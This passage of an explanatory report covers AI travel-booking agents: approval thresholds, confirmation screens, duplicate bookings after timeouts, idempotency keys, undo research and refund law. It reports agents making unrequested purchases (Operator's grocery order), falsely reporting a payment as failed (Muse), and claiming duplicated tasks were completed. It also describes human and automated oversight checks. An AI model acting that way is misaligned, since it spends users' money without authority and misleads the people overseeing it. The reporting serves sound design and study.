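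These figures are all assumptions, but the rule gives a useful threshold. If an interruption costs $2, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 0.19% for the flight or 10% for the taxi. The best models still fail about a fifth of the tasks in simulated airline tests. Many of those failures wouldn't cost a traveller the whole fare, but the failure rate is so far above 0.19% that, for now, an agent should nearly always ask before it buys a flight.

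The loss from a wrong booking can be much smaller than the price. If the agent books the wrong $640 room at a refundable rate and the traveller notices before the deadline, the traveller may lose only ten minutes. At a nonrefundable rate, a 2% risk of booking the wrong room is an expected loss of $12.80. The loss can also exceed the price, for example if the right flight has become more expensive by the time the traveller finds the error.

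### When the agent misjudges its own risk

The rule works only if the agent has a good estimate of $p$. If the real risk on the flight is 2% but the agent estimates it at 0.1%, it calculates an expected loss of $1.05 and buys the ticket without asking.

Such misjudgements are most likely when a question would help most, because an agent that has chosen the wrong Naples has no reason to check its choice. Liu and colleagues also found little sign in their tests that agents become more careful when more is at stake.

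The agent provider could instead estimate the risk from past bookings. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.19%, however, it would need to see about 1,600 similar flight purchases without a mistake, and a change of model could make that record out of date.

An average loss is also a poor guide for someone who takes one big trip a year. A company that handles 100,000 bookings can treat $21 a flight as a running cost, but the traveller loses either nothing or $1,050. For actions that are hard to reverse, it is therefore safer to have a fixed rule that the agent always stops and asks before a nonrefundable purchase, a cancellation, or a change that gives up a seat, however confident it is. Ordinary software can apply this rule because it depends on the type of command and the fare conditions, not on the model's confidence.

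Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a fixed rule for a programming agent, Claude Code, which writes and runs software. In auto mode, an automated check decides which of the agent's commands can run, but Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

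A fixed rule for when to ask causes needless interruptions. If the agent gets 2% of bookings wrong, 49 out of 50 approval requests are for correct bookings, and people who see that many correct bookings may stop checking.

### A question before the search

Before searching, the agent needs to know what the traveller wants, and a clarifying question such as "Do you mean Naples, Italy?" takes a few seconds to answer. Before paying, it needs the traveller's approval for the specific purchase. An answer to a clarifying question doesn't count as approval, so a traveller who replies "Italy, and the flight doesn't have to be refundable" hasn't yet agreed to buy anything.

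By asking a question early, the agent can avoid a long search in the wrong country, but some facts emerge only later, such as a fare increase or a hotel cleaning fee. The agent can present those facts in a late request for approval. That is a poor time to find out what the traveller meant, though, because the agent has already compared dozens of flights based on a guess.

The agent should also skip questions whose answers wouldn't change the booking. If the cheapest suitable flight is refundable, the agent doesn't need to ask whether the traveller would accept a nonrefundable one.

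For a complicated trip, the agent could present a short plan before it compares individual offers, stating the airport, the nights, what it will treat as essential and what it has assumed. A traveller can correct "two nights in Naples, then two in Rome" more easily as one line of a plan than as four separate bookings. There is some supporting evidence from coding, where Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. This suggests that users review plans more closely, although plans may also need more correction than single commands do.

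### What the traveller should see

A useful confirmation contains the details that would reveal a mistake. For the Naples trip, they could look like this:

| Detail | What the screen shows | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Naples, Italy, with the airport code and the hotel's full address | A room in Florida |
| Dates | Flight lands 12 May, four hotel nights, flight home 16 May | An overnight flight that lands after the first hotel night |
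| Travellers | One adult, with the name as it appears in the passport | A misspelt name or an extra passenger |
| Full price | $1,050 now and $640 at the hotel, $1,690 in total with taxes and fees | A compulsory charge missing from the search result |
| Cancellation terms | Hotel free to cancel until 10 May, flight nonrefundable | The cheaper nonrefundable room |
| Departures from the request | "You didn't say whether the flight should be refundable. This one isn't." | A guess that the traveller would have rejected |

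The last row is the hardest to get right. If the language model writes it, any mistake the model hasn't detected will be missing. Software should fill in as much of the row as possible by comparing the offer with the traveller's saved conditions. The model can then add any assumptions it made that it can identify.

The button should also name the action. "Buy this nonrefundable flight for $1,050" is harder to misunderstand than "Continue", and it makes clear that the traveller isn't yet paying for the hotel.

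### If the price changes while the agent waits

Waiting for an answer can also cost money. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the fare rises by $120 before the traveller replies. The wait then costs $12 on average. Adding $2 for the interruption brings the total to $14, which is still less than the expected loss of $21. But if the chance of an increase is 20%, the total is $26, and under the simple rule the agent should buy without asking.

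Without a fixed rule requiring approval for nonrefundable tickets, the agent could also skip this step because a website warns of "two seats left." If the airline lets customers hold a fare, the agent can do so before asking for approval, which removes most of the time pressure.

An approval should cover only the offer the traveller saw, so the agent has to ask again if the fare goes up. To avoid repeated requests over a few dollars, the traveller could approve "this flight, up to $1,100". The agent would then go ahead only if the flight, dates and refund terms were unchanged. It should check the terms even when the price falls, because a room that drops from $640 to $590 may have switched to a nonrefundable rate.

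An agent should not make a purchase if the user doesn't answer its request for approval. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that OpenAI's agent can in some cases continue on its own when the user doesn't respond to a request for feedback, although it needs the user's input to check out a shopping cart. Continuing is harmless if the agent asked whether to sort hotels by price. If it asked to make a payment, the request should expire and the agent should report that it has bought nothing.

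### How often agents ask

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives an early measurement of how often an agent asks for confirmation when it should. OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. It then trained Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, to ask before completing risky actions such as purchases. In a test of 607 tasks in 20 categories, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it.

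Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes the instructions given to OpenAI's Operator, which required it to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, but not before steps such as adding an item to a cart. This reduces interruptions. OpenAI used other safeguards where it thought confirmation wasn't enough. Operator was supposed to refuse bank transactions, and on some sensitive sites, including email, it paused whenever the user stopped watching.

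Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI tested the model on 100 everyday tasks. The model made 13 mistakes, eight of which the user could have fixed within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious, and included a wrong item in a food order and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. That seems optimistic, because if the agent asks 92% of the time, users have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked to confirm for the risk to fall that much. The 90% and 92% figures come from different sets of tasks, so this is only a rough check, but it shows how much the estimate depends on users paying attention.

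Operator also skipped a confirmation in ordinary use. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records that a user, Geoffrey Fowler, asked it to compare grocery prices and it reportedly placed an order for $31.43. OpenAI acknowledged the failure. The safeguard against unrequested purchases relied on the model to ask for confirmation. A payment tool that required a recorded approval would have blocked the order even though the model didn't ask.

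Operator's 92% figure is too old to describe the agents of late 2026. OpenAI has continued to examine user confirmations in newer models, including in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model behind Dots, reports that Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browser and office tests. This comparison doesn't show how often Astra would buy something without a traveller's permission. OpenAI has also added automated monitoring for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, so detection doesn't rely on the user noticing a problem.

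### How often people catch the mistake

Anthropic's published figures on how people respond to approval requests all come from coding. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. That could be sensible, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

To find out whether people were checking the requests they approved, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after the tester had seen 50 or more requests.

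Auto mode's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had let through. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, and the 89% catch rate doesn't measure how often the check stopped harmless commands.

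A traveller would probably do better than 13.6%, because "Naples, Florida" is much easier to recognise as a mistake than a dangerous line of code, and the traveller's own money is at stake. But the decline over a session is a concern for any agent that asks often. Mills similarly warns that human review gets weaker when reviewers have too much to check, lack the right information or trust the AI's output too easily.

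People also turn approvals off more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. The share rose to over 40% with experience, according to a summary of the study from the investment association CFA UK. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so at least some were still supervising it, by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That approach suits coding better than buying nonrefundable tickets, because a programmer can often restore code from a saved version.

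The calculation should also include the chance that the user notices a mistake. If $d$ is that chance, a confirmation prevents an average loss of $p \times L \times d$. The flight has an expected loss of $21, so asking saves an average of $16.80 if the user catches 80% of mistakes and $2.86 if they catch 13.6%. Both are more than the assumed $2 cost of asking. At 5%, the saving is only $1.05, so asking isn't worth it.

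An agent provider can raise $d$ by asking less often about things that don't matter. If the agent books the $20 taxi without asking, the traveller is more likely to read the screen when it asks about the $1,050 flight.

Automated checks are spreading beyond coding. Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans. Such a check could stop a duplicate hotel booking, but it couldn't account for a traveller's decision to fly a day later unless the traveller had told the agent. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run their business, and buying a nonrefundable flight calls for the same caution.

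## How can a failed or wrong booking be undone?

In September 2026 a reporter testing Muse asked it to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California. Muse replied that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the charge had gone through. When the reporter sent a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a Marriott confirmation number. It had made two reservations for the same stay, and hotel staff had to cancel one to spare the reporter another $408 plus taxes and fees.

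These details come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a machine-written French summary of The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. Nobody reviewed the summary before it was published, so some caution is warranted. It doesn't explain why Muse reported a failure or when it made the second reservation. PhocusWire reports that at launch Muse could book some flights through Duffel, a company that connects software to live travel systems, but that Duffel didn't yet offer hotels. Muse may therefore have booked the room through its browser, but that is a guess.

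A traveller who believed the message would probably have tried again, and might have paid for yet another room.

### What a timeout leaves unknown

If a seller doesn't answer a request in time, the agent's software stops waiting and reports a timeout. Suppose this happens when the agent tries to book the $640 room in Naples. The request may never have reached the hotel. The hotel may have made the booking and charged the card, but its reply was lost. Or the hotel's system may still be processing the request and make the booking a minute later.

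The agent receives the same error in all three cases. If it tries again, it books the room in the first case and a second room in the other two. If it stops, the traveller may have no room, or may have one without knowing it.

People who book by hand can also make duplicate bookings. National Geographic warns travellers that a booking can go through even if the screen freezes, and that pressing "submit" again can produce two tickets or rooms.

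Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested what agents do when a request isn't confirmed, using simulated services for billing, email and other office work. A hidden record of every completed action showed any duplicates. When the action had gone through and only the reply was missing, six leading models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before trying again. When the request was still in progress, they caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. Typically, the agent checked, found nothing and sent a second request, and then both went through. GPT-6 Astra did best, with duplicates in 25% of these runs.

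The agents rarely told the user. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, they reported the task as completed.

Li's instructions also ended by asking the agent to do everything exactly once, which few travellers would think to say. Among runs in which a check could have revealed what had happened, the share with duplicates rose from 12% to 22% without that sentence.

### Look before trying again

The agent should first look for the booking in the hotel's system of record. If the hotel's reply never arrived, the agent won't have a reference code from it and may have to search by name and dates.

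Checking an intermediary's app is a poor substitute for confirming a cancellation with the hotel. View from the Wing's *Booked A Non-Refundable Hotel By Mistake?* describes a traveller who accidentally booked a nonrefundable room through the rewards company Bilt and asked Bilt to cancel it. The hotel agreed and refunded him, but Bilt never told him. Months later, Bilt's app still showed the booking as active, and he learned of the refund only when he called the hotel.

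If the agent finds a booking, it shouldn't make another. Finding nothing is much less conclusive, because some systems take a few minutes to show new records and a request in progress hasn't created one yet. In Li's test, leading models caused duplicates in about 30% of runs with a failure when they could look up an action, compared with 13% when they couldn't. With no way to check, they usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer.

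Waiting before the check helps if the agent knows how long a request can take. When every delayed request in Li's test took 90 seconds, agents that waited two minutes got the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour got the right result in only 84%.

Li also proves that without a known maximum delay, no amount of checking can be completely safe. Suppose the agent waits ten minutes, finds no booking and books again. If the original request takes eleven minutes, the traveller has two rooms. If the agent waits an hour instead, a request that takes longer than an hour causes the same problem. An agent that never tries again avoids the duplicate but fails to book a room when the first request never arrived.

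### Use the same request number

The better solution is an idempotency key, a number that the agent's software attaches to the first purchase request and reuses for every retry of that purchase. If the hotel has already processed a request with that number, it returns the original booking instead of making another. If the first request is still in progress, only one of the two takes effect.

According to Li, Stripe returns the original charge when a key is repeated with the same details, and an error when the details differ. The agent therefore can't reuse an old key to make a purchase at a new price.

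When Li let every simulated service accept keys, the duplicate rate dropped from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key during a delay caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

Support from the seller matters just as much. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on 12 simulated business tasks, including a wire transfer and a subscription renewal. The models completed 79% of runs when nothing went wrong. The researchers then suppressed the reply to an action that had succeeded, and had the software automatically resend any failed request. The models recovered in only 21% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Adding idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request, raised this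 to only 33%, because most of the services ignored them. When every service honoured the keys, the recovery rate was 97%.

The software should create the key before the first attempt and save it with the purchase that the traveller approved. Sah and colleagues instead calculated the key from the details of the request, so the software gets the same key after a restart. But if a traveller wants two identical rooms, the second request looks like a repeat of the first. And if the price changes from $640 to $645 before a retry, the calculation gives a new key, which no longer protects against a duplicate.

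Idempotency keys also expire. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, treat an expired key as no protection. A key is equally useless if the agent gives up on one hotel and tries another, because the second hotel has no record of the requests sent to the first.

Agents that book through a website often can't use an idempotency key, the identifier that lets a site recognise a repeated request. When the agent clicks "Book now", the site's own code writes the request. That code may attach a key, but the agent usually can't see or choose it, and reloading the page may generate a new one. The site may then treat a second click as an order for a second room. Before clicking again, the agent should check the account's list of trips, the traveller's email and the card activity. If it still can't tell whether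 the booking went through, it should ask a person.

### Compare the bookings with the charges

After any failure, the agent should match every booking with a charge. For a prepaid room in Naples, it might find the following:

| Hotel's record | Card | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| One booking | One charge | Confirm the details and tell the traveller that the error message was wrong |
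| One booking | No charge | Find out whether payment is still due before paying again |
| No booking | One charge | Ask the merchant of record what the charge is for, and don't book elsewhere yet |
| Two bookings | One charge | Find out which booking is paid for, then have the other cancelled |
| Two bookings | Two charges | Have one booking cancelled and its charge refunded |
| No booking | No charge | Retry with the same key, or wait and check again if there is no key |

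In the Marriott case, as Le Fil IA describes it, checking only the card would have missed the problem because the second room had not yet been billed.

A charge on the card may also be temporary. When a bank approves a payment, the amount can appear before the merchant collects it, and it may disappear if the booking fails. The agent should check again after a few days and shouldn't report a refund until the money is back.

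### Why the flight and the hotel can't be one purchase

In a single database, a program can group several changes so that either all of them happen or none do. When a bank moves money between two of its own accounts, for example, it never takes the money from one without adding it to the other.

The Chicago traveller would like the same guarantee for the flight and the hotel, so that either both are booked or neither is, but the airline and the hotel have separate databases. A method called two-phase commit can link such systems. Each company first promises that it can complete its part, and they go ahead only after all have promised. But the airline would have to keep a seat off sale while it waited for a hotel it has no contract with, and if the hotel's system crashed, the airline might have to hold the seat until that system recovered. Airlines and hotels have little reason to accept that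 for a $640 room.

The usual alternative is a saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into steps and gives each one a compensating action that can later offset it. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. For the Naples trip, if the agent books the hotel but then can't buy the flight, the compensating action is to cancel the hotel.

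Cancelling a booking doesn't always undo all its effects. The hotel may keep a fee, the refund may take days, and someone else may have booked the room if the traveller wants it back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests sorting actions in advance by whether software can offset them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. A refundable room would fall in the first group, a flight with a change fee in the second and a nonrefundable flight in the third.

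### Buy the nonrefundable part last

Suppose the flight is nonrefundable and the second of the two bookings fails 5% of the time. If the agent buys the $1,050 flight first and then can't get a hotel, the traveller could lose the whole fare. The expected loss is 0.05 × $1,050, or $52.50.

If the agent instead books the freely cancellable room first and can't buy the flight, it cancels the room and the traveller loses almost nothing. The traveller could still lose money if the cancellation fails and nobody notices before the deadline. If that happened 2% of the time, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 0.02 × $640, or 64 cents.

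The expected loss is $52.50 only if the flight is worthless without that hotel, which is usually too pessimistic. The agent still has $750 to spend on another room in Naples. If it finds one for the full $750, the traveller pays $110 more than planned, and the expected loss is only $5.50. Some tickets can also be cancelled for free shortly after purchase. But the agent gains very little by buying the flight first, so it is still worth booking in the right order.

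If neither booking is refundable, the agent should compare the expected loss from buying each one first. With the same 5% failure rate, the expected loss is $32 if it buys the $640 room first and $52.50 if it buys the flight first, so the room should come first. If the flight were much more likely to fail than the hotel, buying it first could be better.

If the airline offers holds, the agent can reduce the risk further by holding the flight, booking the refundable room and then paying for the flight. The hold stops the fare from rising while the agent books the room. The agent should check whether the hold costs anything and, before it books the room, when the hold expires.

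Compensating actions can go wrong too. If the hotel doesn't reply to a cancellation request, the agent can't tell whether the room is cancelled. Zhu and colleagues don't let an agent compensate a step while a later step that depends on it may still take effect. Suppose the agent has booked the hotel and its request to buy the flight times out. If it cancels the hotel at once and the purchase then goes through, the traveller has a $1,050 flight and no room. The agent should keep the hotel booking until it knows whether the flight purchase went through, unless the free-cancellation deadline is about to pass.

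### What research on undo has found

Early research treated undo as a way to let agents work with less supervision. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the action beforehand. Their system lets a user reverse an agent's actions where possible and limits the damage from those that can't be reversed. For example, the user might let the agent read emails but not send them.

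That argument works better for deleting a file than for buying a ticket. A traveller who doesn't take a second to read the word "nonrefundable" before paying may lose $1,050.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga method to groups of agents, using travel booking as an example. The system records each action, how to reverse it and which other actions depend on it. If a flight booking fails, the system can work out that it also has to cancel the hotel. The paper reports that the system was more consistent than standalone language models in planning tests, such as coordinating a Thanksgiving dinner or guests' journeys to a wedding when something unexpected happens. Replanning a journey is much easier than getting a hotel to refund a paid room, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the system would handle real cancellations.

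*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the right compensating action and its inputs. If the model makes up a booking reference, it could cancel the wrong room. It would be safer for the agent's software to save the cancellation command and the reference when it makes the booking.

Other systems return the agent to an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and its environment from a checkpoint, and keeps a record of what went wrong so that the agent can try something else. It also cites WebRollback, which does something similar for browsing. This can help an agent that gets lost while browsing hotel pages, but going back to the page before payment doesn't cancel the payment.

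Sah and colleagues show how much recovery depends on when the failure happens. They interrupted four of their tasks at three different points:

| When the failure happened | Automatic retry | Check first, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything had changed | 77% recovered | 77% recovered |
| Partway through a change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, with the reply lost | 43% | 75% |

A failure partway through is the hardest to recover from because repeating the whole action and leaving it alone are both wrong. The closest case in travel is an agency that has charged the card but hasn't issued the ticket. Checking first worked on only one of the four tasks at this stage. On the other three, the agent either couldn't see the unfinished change or had no permitted way to repair it. The percentages could be very different for travel because there were so few tasks and all of them were simulated.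 The researchers also added the "check first" method after the main experiment.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, also found that checking first and reusing a key significantly reduced duplicates without much effect on how many tasks the agent completed. They tested one small model on two simulated office tasks.

Zhu and colleagues studied how an agent should choose whether to check, wait, retry, compensate or ask for help. They gave two language models the same evidence about a failed task, with or without a next action recommended by a planning program. Separate software blocked unsafe actions either way. With the recommendation, the models completed the task in a way the evidence could confirm in 30 of 58 cases, compared with 9 without it. But in a separate test without language models, the planner and three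 simpler methods each completed 28 of 37 tasks, so simple rules might have produced equally good advice.

The planner also had a list of everything that could have gone wrong, including possible delays. Even with that list, the models left almost half of the cases unresolved, and an agent booking a hotel room has no such list.

Little research on AI agents deals with undoing their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back an action.

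### Handing the problem to a person

The agent should ask for help when it can't find out whether a payment went through and can't safely retry, when a charge has no matching booking, or when a seller doesn't confirm a cancellation. It needs to ask early enough for someone to act. If free cancellation ends on 10 May, a message that evening may be too late.

Safety software can make agents less likely to ask a person for help. With one safeguard in Li's test, the model was told that the software would check before any retry. When requests were still in progress, GPT-6 Sol asked for help in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The software's check couldn't detect those requests either, so the message led the model to rely on a check that didn't work.

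Once the agent has asked for help, it should not retry, book replacements or cancel anything related to the problem. Otherwise a hotel employee might cancel one of two duplicate rooms while the agent cancels the other. The agent can keep looking up bookings and charges, since that changes nothing. It should also say plainly that the outcome is unknown, for example, "I don't know whether the payment went through, so please don't book again yet." Saying "The payment failed" is much riskier because it could prompt a second booking.

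The person who takes over needs a record that doesn't depend on the agent's memory of events. If the Naples hotel had two bookings, it might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| What the traveller approved | One refundable room in Naples, Italy, 12 to 16 May, for $640 |
| Each attempt | 2:02 p.m. and 2:06 p.m. Chicago time, with the seller, the amount and any idempotency key |
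| Each reply | A timeout, then a confirmation number, with screenshots |
| The latest check | At 2:20 p.m., two bookings at the hotel and one charge on the card |
| The terms | Free cancellation until 10 May |
| What is still unclear | Which of the two bookings the charge paid for |

The traveller should get a copy too, to show to the hotel or the agent provider.

Good records can help a traveller get money back even when the mistake is human. The Post Newspaper's *Priceline canceled my reservation and left me with a $360 bill* (2026) describes a traveller, Charles Marcus, whose two hotel rooms Priceline cancelled without his consent. He had paid $502, and booking the same rooms again cost him $862. A Priceline employee admitted the error by phone, but the company refused for months to pay the $360 difference. It refunded him after the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott intervened and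 Marcus supplied phone logs and an earlier email from Priceline admitting the mistake. Marcus had already given the company a call log and receipts, so Elliott's involvement was probably a large part of why it paid.

Elliott suggests that Marcus might have done better to wait for a solution before rebooking, because online agencies are reluctant to reimburse customers who buy a replacement themselves. Waiting is also risky if the hotel is filling up. An agent shouldn't make that choice alone, but it can show the traveller what a refundable replacement would cost and how long it is likely to be available.

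Elliott also recommends getting any promise in writing. A traveller writing on View from the Wing did this after booking a prepaid room for the wrong night through another rewards company, Rove. He called the hotel, got it to agree by email to cancel, and sent the email to Rove over chat. Rove returned his points during that chat.

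## When can the traveller cancel and get the money back?

A booking that an agent makes by mistake is normally still valid. The hotel in Naples, Florida, offered a room, received a name and card number, and confirmed the sale. Courts can sometimes undo a contract if one side knew that the other was making a mistake, but the hotel could not have known that this guest was flying to Italy. Any refund from the seller therefore depends first on the terms of the room or fare, and then on travel law. Disputing the charge with the card issuer and claiming compensation from the agent provider are separate routes.

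A traveller who cancels quickly may still not get a refund. In 2023 Heather McKay accidentally booked a hotel for £7,140 and cancelled within minutes, but the hotel, the booking platform and the card company all refused to refund her. Other hotels are more generous. The traveller who booked a nonrefundable room through Bilt got his money back because the hotel agreed to it, but an agent can't promise that a hotel will agree.

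### The first 24 hours of a US flight booking

Buyers of airline tickets have more protection in the United States. An airline must either hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. The current rule, *§ 259.5 Customer Service Plan* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers reservations made at least a week before departure. It also applies to foreign airlines on flights to or from the United States, so the Chicago traveller's flight to Naples qualifies.

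The airline chooses which of the two to offer. Nearly all let customers cancel, but Qatar Airways and Turkish Airlines offer a hold instead, according to *24 Hour Cancellation Policy*, a guide from the flight-deals company Going. Those two airlines charge their usual cancellation fees once the customer has paid, so an agent should check which option an airline offers before paying.

According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's passenger guide, *Refunds*, the rule doesn't apply to tickets booked through online travel agencies or "other third-party agents", although they can choose to offer something similar. If an airline and a travel agency both quote $1,050 for the same flight, the AI agent should therefore normally buy from the airline.

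It is less clear how the rule applies to an AI agent. If the agent fills in the airline's own web form with the traveller's details, the airline has made the sale and the agent is doing what a human assistant would do, so the traveller should have the 24 hours to cancel. If the agent provider gets the ticket through an intermediary, as Muse reportedly does for some flights, the sale looks much more like a travel agency's. The traveller sees the same chat window in both cases, so the agent should say who is selling the ticket.

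The 24-hour rule also doesn't require the airline to change a date or correct a misspelt name for free. The traveller can cancel and book again, but at the new fare, so if the price has risen from $1,050 to $1,170, correcting the name costs $120. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013) also lets an airline require the traveller to cancel a whole round trip if its price depended on buying both flights together. A passenger who wants to cancel only the outbound flight, as Colleen McCarthy did, therefore can't rely on the rule to keep the return flight.

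When the rule applies, the airline has to offer a full refund in the original form of payment. It may also offer travel credit, but under the department's guidance the credit should not be preselected or more prominent than the refund. An agent that cancels through a website should still check whether it has selected the refund or the credit.

The 24 hours start when the agent makes the reservation, so if it buys at 3 a.m. and the traveller reads the message at 8 a.m., five hours have already passed. The agent should send the full itinerary at once and say when free cancellation ends. A trip that starts in five days has no free cancellation period, which is a good reason to require the traveller's confirmation for late bookings, even if the agent may book further ahead without it.

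### When the airline cancels or changes the flight

A traveller who buys a nonrefundable ticket and then decides not to go gets no refund if the flight operates as scheduled. But if the airline cancels or significantly changes the flight, the U.S. Code's *§ 42305. Refunds for cancelled or significantly delayed or changed flights* requires the airline to refund even a nonrefundable ticket in full, provided that the passenger turns down the new flight and any voucher.

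A significant change includes leaving at least six hours earlier or arriving at least six hours later than planned on an international trip, or three hours on a domestic one. A different departure or arrival airport, an extra connection or a downgrade to a lower cabin also counts. The airline has seven business days to refund a credit card payment and 20 days to refund other forms of payment.

A traveller who bought directly from the airline gets the refund automatically. If an intermediary made the sale, the traveller needs to know which company charged the card, because that company, the merchant of record, owes the refund. The eCFR's *§ 399.80 Unfair and deceptive practices of ticket agents* requires an agency that is the merchant of record to refund the fare when the customer asks. For credit card purchases, the agency has seven business days, counted from when the airline sends it the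 necessary information. An AI agent that watches for cancelled flights should therefore also check whether an agency was the merchant of record and, if so, request the refund.

A travel agency can keep its service fee if it clearly disclosed the fee at purchase and did more than process payment for a flight the customer had found. An AI agent's main service is finding the flight, so a provider that sold tickets as an agency could probably keep a properly disclosed fee even if the flight was cancelled.

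A careless agent can also lose the traveller a refund. When an airline cancels a flight, it often offers another flight or a voucher. If the traveller rejects the offer, or ignores it and doesn't fly, the airline owes a refund. If the agent accepts a new flight and the traveller takes it, the airline doesn't. A spending limit wouldn't prevent this, so the rules on when the agent may change bookings must also cover these offers, and the agent should ask the traveller before accepting one.

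These rules may weaken. Under them, a flight that gets a new number counts as cancelled, but the Department of Transportation has said it won't enforce refunds for renumbered flights until 7 July 2027, as long as the passenger is rebooked and the flight operates without a significant change. An agent that sees a new flight number in May 2027 therefore shouldn't tell the traveller to expect $1,050. The department is also preparing a rule that would narrow the definition of a cancellation, according to *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cozen O'Connor. CBS News' *Airline delay rule that could affect hotel, meal vouchers pushed back* (2026) reported in October that travellers could still get refunds for cancelled and significantly delayed flights.

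None of this helps with the hotel, which the traveller still has to cancel on whatever terms the agent accepted.

### Why the 14-day right doesn't cover most trips

Shoppers in the EU and the UK can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, but this right generally doesn't cover hotel rooms. A traveller or a language model could easily miss this exception.

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives travellers no right to withdraw from accommodation bookings for a specific date or period. Almost none of the directive applies to passenger transport, so the right to withdraw never covers flights either. The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations of 2013 contain equivalent exceptions.

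The reason, according to the directive's preamble, is that the business has set aside capacity it may struggle to fill if the customer withdraws. Unlike a shop that can resell a returned coat, a hotel can't sell the night of 12 May on 13 May. With a 14-day right to withdraw, a guest could book rooms at five hotels in the week before a trip and cancel four on the day of arrival.

Neither the EU nor the UK has a general equivalent of the American 24-hour rule. Going notes that UK policies vary by airline. British Airways gives a full refund within 24 hours of booking, while easyJet deducts an administration fee. An agent therefore has to read the policy of the airline it is booking with.

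### Is the agent provider selling a package?

Travellers in the EU and the UK have much stronger protection if the flight and the hotel form a package. The company that puts the package together, called the organiser, is responsible for the whole trip, including the parts other companies provide. If an agent provider became an organiser, it would have to insure travellers' money against its own insolvency, help them when something went wrong, and take responsibility for the hotel's service.

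The EU's Package Travel Directive of 2015 starts from two different types of travel service, such as a flight and a hotel, bought for the same trip. They form a package if one company combines them in a single contract. They can also form one under separate contracts, and the most relevant ways for an agent are these:

- The traveller selects both services at a single point of sale before agreeing to pay.
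- A company offers or charges for them at a total price.
- The traveller books the first service online, the seller passes the traveller's name, payment details and email address to a second seller, and the traveller books with that seller within 24 hours.

The third test has proved too narrow, according to the European Parliament and Council's directive *amending Directive (EU) 2015/2302 to make the protection of travellers more effective* (2026). Under the revision, the first seller only has to pass the second seller personal data that identifies the traveller, such as a phone number or a social media account. An IP address isn't enough because it identifies only a device.

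Under the revision, a company that suggests an extra booking can also become the organiser. This happens if it invites a traveller to add a hotel before the traveller has booked anything, and the traveller then books both services at the same point of sale within 24 hours, unless the company clearly said when it made the invitation that the combination would not be a package. A link in an email or a prompt during booking can be an invitation, but a hotel tab on a website isn't one by itself.

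The revised Package Travel Directive doesn't apply yet. *Revision of the Package Holidays Directive*, a briefing by the law firm HFW, explains that it entered into force on 28 May 2026 and that member states have 28 months to write it into national law. That gives them until September 2028, and Travel Extra's *EU parliament debates major update to the Package Travel Directive* (2026) reports that they then have up to six months to start applying it. A trip in May 2027 therefore falls under the 2015 directive's tests. The EU's revision doesn't change the UK's own 2018 regulations, which are based on the 2015 directive.

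An American buying from an American agent provider probably couldn't use any of this, so suppose instead that a traveller in Dublin asks for a flight and a hotel in Naples at the same prices.

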